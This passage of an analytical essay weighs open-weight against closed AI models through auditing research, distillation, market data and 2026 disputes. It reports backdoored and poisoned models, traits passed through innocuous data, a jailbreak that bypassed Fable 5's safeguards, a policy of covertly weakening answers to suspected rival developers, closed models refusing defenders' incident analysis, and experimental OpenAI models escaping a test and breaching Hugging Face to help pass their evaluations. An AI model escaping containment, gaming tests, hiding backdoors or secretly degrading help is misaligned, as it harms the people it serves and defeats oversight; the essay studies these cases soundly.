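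The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored the rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups closest to the hidden behaviour all came first. For political censorship in Qwen2.5, the score was 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order. For a model built like those in *Sleeper Agents*, it was 0.40, compared with 0.17. An auditor would still have to read the top groups and work out what they had in common. The researchers also added a few groups near the triggers by hand, which may have made the task easier than a real audit. The method must start from a clean model, so it works best when someone has already built one independently of the suspect model's developer.

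### What a student learns from its teacher

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one. If the teacher has written a text *y* in response to a prompt *x*, the usual way to distil it is to adjust the student's weights to reduce

loss = − Σ log *p*(next token of *y*, given *x* and the tokens so far),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher chose. Suppose the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and the student gives that word a probability of 0.5. Its loss on the word is 0.69. Training might raise the probability to 0.9, which cuts the loss to 0.11.

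If the distiller can see the teacher's full list of probabilities, the student can copy that list directly and learn, for example, that the teacher gave "Sydney" 8% and "banana" almost nothing. Closed services usually show only the text. The student would still learn the same probabilities from enough samples, because a word that the teacher uses 8% of the time will turn up in about 8% of the answers, but this takes many more examples.

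Early results suggested that models trained on another model's answers mostly learned its style, without much of its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. These students picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised manner, and human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the training closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They concluded that open developers would gain more by building better base models than by imitating proprietary ones.

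Reasoning models made copying much more effective, because their answers show a student model the intermediate steps as well as the result. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model, R1. The student with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest, against 79.8% for R1 itself. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, solved 47.0%.

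Much smaller datasets also help, though not on every test. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on an existing set of 1,000 reasoning examples. Its score rose from 33.8% to 41.9% on a graduate-level science test and from 77.0% to 84.6% on a general maths test, but did not improve on AIME. The 2023 advice to start with a good base model still holds, because the base models of 2025 had already learned far more mathematics than their predecessors and needed only a few examples to use it.

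The traits a student inherits besides skill depend heavily on the examples it sees. R1's six official students censored only 0.15 to 0.30% of the prompts that R1 censored. Naseh and colleagues then added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to their set of 1,000 examples, and the student trained on them censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its maths and science scores hardly changed, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed the censorship.

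Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight student refused a wide range of subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, although Naseh and colleagues reported a censorship rate of 0.15% for the same model. The wording of the requests may explain some of the disagreement. Most of Naseh's prompts came from Reddit and Twitter, whereas Rager's method searched for topics that the model refused and had the model write the requests. A company that checks a distilled model with one set of questions could therefore get a very misleading answer.

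Checking the examples before training does not always keep unwanted traits out of a copied model, because some traits pass through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a teacher model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a student model on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students also picked up harmful tendencies from a misbehaving teacher's numbers, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations.

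The student reliably picked up the teacher's trait only if both came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation. Suppose that both start with weights *θ*, and that training gives the teacher its trait by moving its weights a short distance to *θ* + *d*. If the student then takes a small training step to match the teacher's outputs, on any prompts, its weights cannot move against *d* and will usually move at least partly along it. The student may therefore pick up the trait even though the prompts have nothing to do with owls. If the student has a different base model, its weights mean different things, so matching the teacher's lists of numbers doesn't particularly push it towards the trait.

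The condition matters for anyone who wants a copy they can trust. A company that distils Claude into its own base model faces little risk from this route, although openly biased answers could still influence its model. A company that suspects a fork of Llama is faulty, and starts over by training the original Llama on the fork's harmless-looking answers, could reintroduce the fault.

### Models that outsiders can build again

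The few rebuilds open to inspection are the fully open models, which come with their training data and code. Olmo 3 is from the research institute Ai2, Apertus is the Swiss public consortium's national model, and Marin is a Stanford-led project that publishes its experiments as it runs them.

A common estimate of pre-training compute is six operations per weight per token of training text. The last column converts that estimate to dollars at the earlier rate of $139 million per 10^26 operations.

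| Model | Released | Weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Cost of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 12.7 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | $0.8 million |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | $9 million |
| Marin 32B | Late 2025 | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |

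Ai2's estimate for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was higher, at about $2.75 million, because it included post-training. It covers 1,024 H100 chips for 56 days at $2 an hour each. None of these figures includes staff or the earlier experiments.

The results roughly match those of open-weight models of similar size, sometimes after a delay. Marin 8B beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then ten months old, on 14 of 19 standard tests. Apertus 70B about matched Llama 3.1 70B in general language understanding but was weaker in factual knowledge. Closed models were well ahead. Olmo 3's reasoning model solved somewhat more than 70% of the problems in AIME 2025, while GPT-5, released three months earlier, solved about 95%. Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about ten times the compute used for Apertus and more than fifty times that used for Olmo 3.

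Fully open developers have also released models less often. Lambert, who has worked on OLMo, presented a timeline in October 2026 in which Olmo 3 was still the latest fully open model, although the open-weight models continued to GLM-5.3 in August. A fully open model is therefore a poor choice for someone who needs frontier performance, and it checks developers' power mainly by letting outsiders learn from its training.

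Suppose a model refuses to discuss a politician. Someone with the weights can confirm the refusal and perhaps locate the part of the network that produces it. But the developer may have trained the model to refuse, or the model may have generalised from other examples without anybody intending it. Rager and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish these explanations without the training data. With the data, a researcher can search for examples of the refusal. If they also have the training code, they can retrain the model without those examples and see whether it still refuses. If the project has also published copies of the model from different stages of training, as Ai2 does, they can estimate when the refusal began and repeat only the later part of training.

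Published training data can also help test auditing methods. Rager and colleagues tried their method on Tülu 3, an Ai2 model whose safety training covers 36 known topics, and found about 30 of them. They had no such list for DeepSeek's models, so they could not know how many forbidden topics they had missed.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, argue that AI researchers should announce their experiments in advance and publish the failures, because otherwise policymakers struggle to tell sound results from unsound ones and companies can exploit the confusion to capture their regulators. Marin already follows much of this advice. Its researchers post their plans before starting a run, and they publicly explained how they changed the 32-billion-weight model's design partway through training because the training kept becoming unstable.

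Even when the data is published, faults in it may go unnoticed, because nobody can read six trillion tokens. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights. An AI monitor could search a large collection for such documents, but it would also flag many harmless ones.

Rebuilt models are also less independent of one another than their separate origins suggest. Olmo 3 is partly a distillation of Alibaba's Qwen models, because its post-training used answers they generated. Outsiders know this because Ai2 published the data. Most developers also pre-train on much the same web pages. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in training data and evidence that it influenced models' answers about China. The developer still seems to matter more than the language of the question.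 *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compares answers to 145 political questions and finds that every model refused more often in Chinese, but that the difference between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the difference between languages.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt shows how hard it can be to trace such an influence. Ko asked this American model whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Its probability of answering yes was 0.03 in English and 0.06 in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, but 0.91 in the simplified characters used in mainland China. The two Chinese versions were otherwise identical. Ordinary web text may be the cause, because in a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in traditional characters. But NVIDIA also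 lists post-training data made with Chinese companies' models, and Ko could not determine whether that data had contributed, which would take a second training run without it.

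## Market data on prices, switching and concentration

Capable open-weight models have been on the market since early 2025, so records now exist of who uses them and what closed developers charge. In the *g* + *s* model, a closed developer has less room to overcharge when customers would switch to a near-equal alternative.

### How much business goes to open-weight models

Three companies hold 88% of the American business market for AI models, according to a widely quoted estimate. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites it as evidence that a few firms can set prices and dictate terms. The article's author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, and credits the estimate to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

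Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 American decision-makers that November for Menlo's annual report on AI in business, *2025*. Respondents estimated what share of their AI work ran on each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the scale of each company's use and compared the results with published financial figures. They put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. The combined 88% is therefore a rough estimate of the three developers' share of American companies' spending on API access in late 2025. It leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions and spending outside the United States, and it predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

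Other samples put OpenAI first. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) uses logs from over 20,000 organisations that monitor their AI applications with Langfuse's software. OpenAI had 55.3% of that use, Google 13.1% and Anthropic 7.3%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by a16z, another venture capital firm, gives OpenAI about 56% of companies' spending. Anthropic's lead in 2025 is therefore doubtful, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had at least three-quarters of the use in both Menlo's and Langfuse's figures.

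Estimates of the open-weight share vary much more. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. The investor Tunguz gives a later figure for OpenRouter in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Menlo Ventures (2025) also surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in the summer before its annual report.

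| Source | Date | What it measures | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | July 2025 | AI work at start-ups and large companies | 13% |
| Tully and colleagues | November 2025 | Estimated spending by US companies | 11% |
| Demirer and colleagues | August 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | 45% |
| Demirer and colleagues | December 2025 | Tokens on OpenRouter | 25% |
| Tunguz | Mid-2026 | Tokens on OpenRouter | 69% |

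The difference is partly due to who the customers are. OpenRouter mostly serves app developers and start-ups, which readily adopt Chinese models. Large companies were much more cautious, and Tully and colleagues found that Chinese models made up only 1% of these companies' API use.

Token counts also overstate open-weight models' share of spending, because open models cost less per token. If an open model's tokens cost a tenth as much as a closed model's, 69% of the tokens would make up 18% of spending. If they cost three-tenths as much, open models' share of spending would be 40%. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese open models grew to more than half of its traffic.

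Even so, Menlo's 11% is probably out of date. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models were open-weight, and DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests after Google had led for 51 weeks. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks, which mainly hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Tunguz still thinks open models account for only a fraction of all AI use.

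### What closed developers charge

Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Competition among hosting companies also grew quickly, with the number listed on OpenRouter rising from 27 in late 2024 to 90 a year later. Each of the 14 most widely hosted open models had at least ten hosts.

List prices for closed models hardly reacted. Weighted by use, a closed model's price had a 0.9% chance of changing in a given week, or about one change every two years. For open models the chance was 10.5%, or about one change every ten weeks. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, even after DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. Anthropic charged nearly the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

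Customers got much more for their money because each new model was better than the last. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the lowest price of GPT-4's level of ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. Mozilla's figure is only sixtyfold over 45 months, so the estimates depend heavily on which models count as equivalent. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token changed little in 2025 because they kept moving to better models.

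It is hard to tell how much of this improvement open models caused. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found a statistical break in the trend of token prices in May 2024 and interpreted it as the point where competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. But a test for a break can't show what caused it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o that month, so competition among closed developers could have produced the break by itself. Better algorithms and chips would also have lowered prices.

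*How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, argues that a closed developer facing a cheap open rival should cut prices for customers who gain a moderate amount from a better model. Those who gain little will leave anyway, and those who gain a lot will stay. But the economists also think providers have kept prices low to win users quickly, which they might have done without any open rivals.

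A model's release date can wrongly suggest that it was built in response to a competitor. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, cheap model, on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after DeepSeek-R1. Google had already offered a free experimental version in December, so R1 could have influenced the price but not the decision to build the model.

Companies that host the same open model compete less fiercely than the theory of contestable markets would suggest. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts of the same model on the same day and estimated that a host that cut its price by 10% would gain only about 12% more traffic. Nearly all customers would move to the cheapest host if they cared only about price, but they also care about speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many of them. MIRI's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* also found large differences in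 list prices for the same model, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from list prices.

Open models' discount is smaller near the frontier. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model, which scored three points higher. Open developers can also raise prices, as DeepSeek did on 16 August, when it increased its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. This was the first such increase by an open-weight developer that Mozilla had recorded. Competition from other hosts of DeepSeek's weights still limits what it can charge.

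If a company pays $100,000 a month for a closed model when an open model with the same benchmark score would cost $10,000, it must think staying is worth at least $90,000 a month, unless it has never compared the two. The closed model may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, or switching may be expensive. The company's decision to stay doesn't show how much worse a deal it would accept, because it might already be close to leaving.

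### How financial markets reacted to releases

If investors thought open models weakened closed developers, asset prices might move when new models come out. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked for such movements around 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025. The 23 open releases included models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The 24 closed ones came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

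An earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of mostly closed models. Björkegren added the open ones and estimated, for each kind of bond,

Δ*y*(*t*) = *μ* + Σ *α*(*s*) + Σ *β*(*s*) + error.

Here Δ*y*(*t*) is the change in the yield on day *t*, and *μ* is its usual daily drift. For every open release within 15 trading days of day *t*, the equation adds *α*(*s*), the typical effect *s* days before or after an open release. It adds *β*(*s*) in the same way for closed releases. The sum of all the *α*(*s*) terms from *s* = −15 to *s* = 15 is the total movement in the yield around an open release.

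| Asset | Around closed releases | Around open releases |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year US government bond yield | Fell 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points | Rose 0.11 to 0.15 points |
| 30-year inflation-protected bond yield | Fell 0.07 to 0.10 points | Rose 0.07 to 0.09 points |
| 1-year US government bond yield | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Expected inflation | Fell | Rose |
| US dollar | Weakened | Strengthened |

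Longer-term corporate bonds moved much like government bonds. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect on yields was close to zero. The difference between open and closed releases held up in most checks, including shorter and longer windows, placebo dates and leaving out individual releases. The rise around open releases was less certain and in some tests was not distinguishable from the normal trend. Neither a model's benchmark scores nor its distance from the frontier explained the difference, and Chinese open models had about the same effect as other open models.

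Björkegren suggests several explanations. Open models may lead many more companies to borrow and invest in AI, which would raise interest rates. Investors may expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe, either of which gives people less reason to save. The release dates may also have coincided with other news. With 47 releases and a window of 31 trading days around each, an average day fell within about two windows, so the regression had to divide each day's movement among the overlapping releases.

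Share prices would test more directly whether closed developers can overcharge, but Björkegren's results were inconclusive. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, and some disappeared when he added data from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares to test. Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, but it sells chips, so the fall mainly reflected doubts about spending on AI.

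### Companies that switched

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported on a seven-month investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They had said much the same in July in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

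IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises some 250,000 support cases and calls. It also reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and that neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one.

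Alibaba therefore cannot cut off the Qwen models that Airbnb already runs, but it earns nothing directly from them. The chairmen warn that the terms for new models are getting stricter and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones. They compare the situation to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is fair for a company that has built its products around a model and needs regular updates, but less so for one that can keep using the version it has.

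Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, Cursor's customers could not have chosen to avoid Moonshot, because they did not know they were relying on its work.

The three companies wanted lower costs or more control over their software, and none is known to have switched to escape a developer's abuse. The World Economic Forum article describes a case that came closer. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack, leading closed models refused to help because their safeguards treated the work as hacking, so the staff used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead. Few customers could have changed models as easily as Hugging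 Face, whose business is hosting them.

### What keeps customers in place

Menlo's July 2025 survey found that only 11% of respondents had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had not changed model. One respondent had built prototypes with Llama and DeepSeek but now ran everything on closed models, because the open ones had fallen behind.

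Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern among customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud. About half of those customers used more than one model by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier, but most of that half sent over 90% of their traffic to one model. On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. OpenRouter's interface makes switching easy, so its customers show what people do when *s* is low.

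Model quality matters most for difficult work. Programmers on OpenRouter used models that averaged 0.51 on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, while people translating text used models that averaged 0.32. The best model scored more than 0.7, yet 90% of all tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Most of this work did not need the best model, so that model's quality would not have kept customers from switching.

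Practical difficulties may deter more developers from open models than poor performance does. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Only 17% said open models did not perform well enough. More named the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%), maintenance (24%) and difficult deployment (23%). Being large seemed to help companies get closed models into production, but not open ones.

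DoorDash gave investigators a rare estimate of how long it takes to switch models. It said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one that was part of a larger system might take six months. Leaving a closed model would presumably involve similar work, such as testing the replacement and rewriting instructions.

Closed services also come with security audits, compliance with American health-privacy law and promises not to keep customers' data. A bank or hospital that ran an open model itself would have to arrange much of this. Long contracts and volume discounts can also keep customers from switching, but list prices do not reflect them, so their effect is difficult to measure.

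### Lower prices and concentrated control

Closed developers have done very well despite cheap alternatives. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. They also describe investors' fear that good open models will destroy closed developers' profit margins. That has not happened so far, although revenue might have grown even faster without open models.

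By some measures, the sale of AI models has become less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage market share, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. Du calculates that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from about two equal companies to about five. But Demirer and colleagues found much higher values within individual uses on OpenRouter, with programming between 3,000 and 5,000 and translation at almost 8,000.

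New companies have mostly entered the easier parts of the business. In December 2025 OpenRouter listed 75 developers of open models and ten of closed ones, and the number of closed-model developers had not changed since April. The strongest open alternatives also come largely from China. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), House committees cite a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

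Customers who change models may still depend on the same group of companies. Amazon hosts both Claude and open-weight models, and it has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. A business that leaves Claude for an open model on Amazon's cloud therefore still pays one of Anthropic's largest backers for computing, and other hosts need chips from the same few suppliers. Low prices for older abilities also don't give outsiders access to the models that developers keep for themselves.

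Open models therefore probably limit what closed developers can charge for ordinary work, though the size of the effect cannot be measured from these data. The case that they limit developers' political power is much weaker. A company's spending shows which service it preferred, but not whether fear of losing customers kept a developer from censoring a subject or helping a faction. Market shares also leave out people who are affected by AI but do not buy it.

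The House committees found a Chinese military tender from July 2026 that required DeepSeek, and another project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network not connected to the internet. Adoption figures would not distinguish military use like this from commercial use like Airbnb's.

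## How developers and governments behaved in 2026

The companies and officials involved in four disputes from June and July 2026 explained their actions in public, sometimes within hours. Their explanations are evidence of why a developer backs down in a dispute, which market shares do not show.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a policy of giving weaker help to anyone its software flagged as developing a frontier model, for example by building a pre-training pipeline or designing an AI chip. Users could not see this restriction, which is the policy Konwinski criticised. Anthropic disclosed it in one passage of the model's system card, a 319-page document about its abilities and risks.

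Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or retraining a small part of it. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Under Fable 5's other new restrictions, a request about hacking or biology went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. AI developers would get no notice, so they could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake.

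Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason for the restriction. The company feared that Claude would speed up other developers, whose systems might pose similar risks without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, a rule that Anthropic describes as standard in the industry. But such terms mainly restrain customers who intend to follow them, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

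A filter also works much faster than enforcing a contract. To enforce its terms in court, Anthropic would have to identify the offender and prove what it had done, and a company that bought Claude's answers from a third party might never have agreed to the terms. A filter acts immediately and without a judge. An innocent customer therefore gets no hearing and, if the filter is invisible, does not know there is anything to dispute.

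The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Lambert, who builds open models, called the loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that developers exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that researchers using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help.

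Jeremy Howard, the co-founder of fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own frontier research. In a post quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he proposed instead that the developer with the top-ranked model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else do so. Howard thought this would keep the frontier from advancing, which is too strong, because a rival could use the model to overtake Anthropic. But his objection to Anthropic's rule is sound, because the rule makes AI safer only if Anthropic is more careful than the developers it slows down. The rule is little evidence of Anthropic's motive, since a company that merely wanted to protect its lead would have written the same one.

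Anthropic walked back the policy on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune. In a longer explanation from its account for developers, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so it has to be robust, which takes time to build. The company said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false alarms. It published a revised system card on 11 June.

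The restriction remained. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic also added a national-security argument, that it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their own AI chips. Willison would have preferred the company to drop this category of refusals, but the restriction was still in force in September. Developers pay for most requests that this filter refuses, according to Anthropic's documentation from that month. The charge is meant to deter large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

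Public protest clearly caused the reversal. Customers had no time to leave in large numbers, and the requests at issue were a tiny part of Anthropic's business. Fable 5 was the strongest public model by a wide margin, so customers had nothing equally good to switch to. In Clark, Golder and Golder's model, complaints work only when an organisation needs the people who complain. Anthropic hardly needed these researchers' subscriptions, but it may well have needed their good opinion. It recruits from the same small field, presents itself as the developer that puts safety first, and had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing earlier that month.

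The threat of replication may have added a little pressure. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes how the restriction motivated people building open models in the United States. Nvidia had released its first flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the week before the restriction. But new open models would have taken months to affect Anthropic, which changed its policy in about a day.

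The protest also depended on Anthropic's own disclosure. If the company had not mentioned the restriction, someone who got a poor answer about training infrastructure would have had little reason to suspect a restriction. Developers noticed earlier in 2026 when unannounced changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, work less well, but that problem would have affected many more people than a restriction on 0.03% of traffic.

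Replication is more useful against the restriction that remains. A company that wants help with a training pipeline can download GLM-5.2 and run it without Anthropic's filters, though it has to accept a weaker assistant. The model's MIT licence does not forbid building a competitor.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, Hugging Face had a more urgent need to get around closed developers' safeguards, because OpenAI's experimental models had broken into its systems by uploading a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The models then collected credentials and spent a weekend moving through several internal computer clusters. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not which model they used.

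On 21 July, OpenAI identified two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, the models were looking for information that would help them pass OpenAI's tests. Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, object to this description because it shifts attention from OpenAI's decisions. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had not isolated the models properly.

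Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events that the intruder left. This involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code, which closed developers' filters blocked because they did not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems. They used the model to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of the usual days.

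Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, which had been out for only about a month. Complaining to a provider about its filters would not have been a substitute, since even a provider that agreed would have needed time to change them. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models, but that mattered little because the task was well within its abilities. It was more important that the weights were already available and that Hugging Face had the hardware and skills to use them. The company now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

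However, the closed developers were not abusing their power. They had good reasons to refuse requests that contained attack code, and they had no dispute with Hugging Face. The existence of GLM-5.2 did not deter anyone. It was useful as a backup, though that is a more modest benefit than restraining a developer.

Hugging Face cautioned, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." But David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). That conclusion goes too far, because the same filters also block real attackers who don't have an equally capable open-weight model. Providers could instead check defenders' identities in advance and give them fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

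Under such a scheme, the provider would still decide who counts as a defender. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Delangue runs a business that depends on open models, but his remark accurately describes what the company gained.

Hugging Face mainly needed a capable model it could run on its own machines, and in July 2026 most of the best candidates happened to be Chinese. Sherman argues that a ban on Chinese models would have left the company with only the American models that had refused to help, but this probably overstates the importance of the model's nationality. An American open-weight model such as Nemotron 3 Ultra might also have worked, although nobody seems to have tried it on this log.

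### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the Hugging Face intrusion, the US government showed that it could cut off all users of a closed model at once. Anthropic received the government's order on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two models share the same weights, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is only for vetted partners. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

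The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic obeyed but objected in a statement the same day. It argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

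The government did not seem to want a permanent ban. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) reports that the department's letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, nearly three weeks after the order.

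Nobody could have copied Fable 5 while it was unavailable. Its weights were secret, outsiders had had only three days to collect its outputs, and a rebuild takes months. Customers therefore had to use models that already existed, such as Opus 4.8, an open-weight model or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which The Next Web called the strongest model still available to developers. They lost *g*, the difference in value between Fable 5 and the model they fell back on. Customers who wanted Fable 5 back also had to pay the cost of switching twice, in June and again in July, so for some companies it would have been cheaper to wait for its return.

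A customer who moved to OpenAI was still exposed to the same government's influence. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the administration asked OpenAI to delay its next model, GPT-5.6. DW reports that the administration asked the company to offer the model only to vetted partners. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials.

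A German hospital that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would have noticed no change on 12 June. But it would still have depended on foreign suppliers for new chips and on the model's publisher for the next version.

Woodward and Rogoyski draw lessons for other countries from the order, which cut off businesses and government users in allied states without warning or contractual remedy. They think few states can afford to train frontier models, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running them. They recommend that other states negotiate guarantees of access, build computing centres to run models themselves, keep open-weight models in reserve and share projects with their neighbours. They find the open-weight reserve more capable than people commonly assume, but also "more politically exposed".

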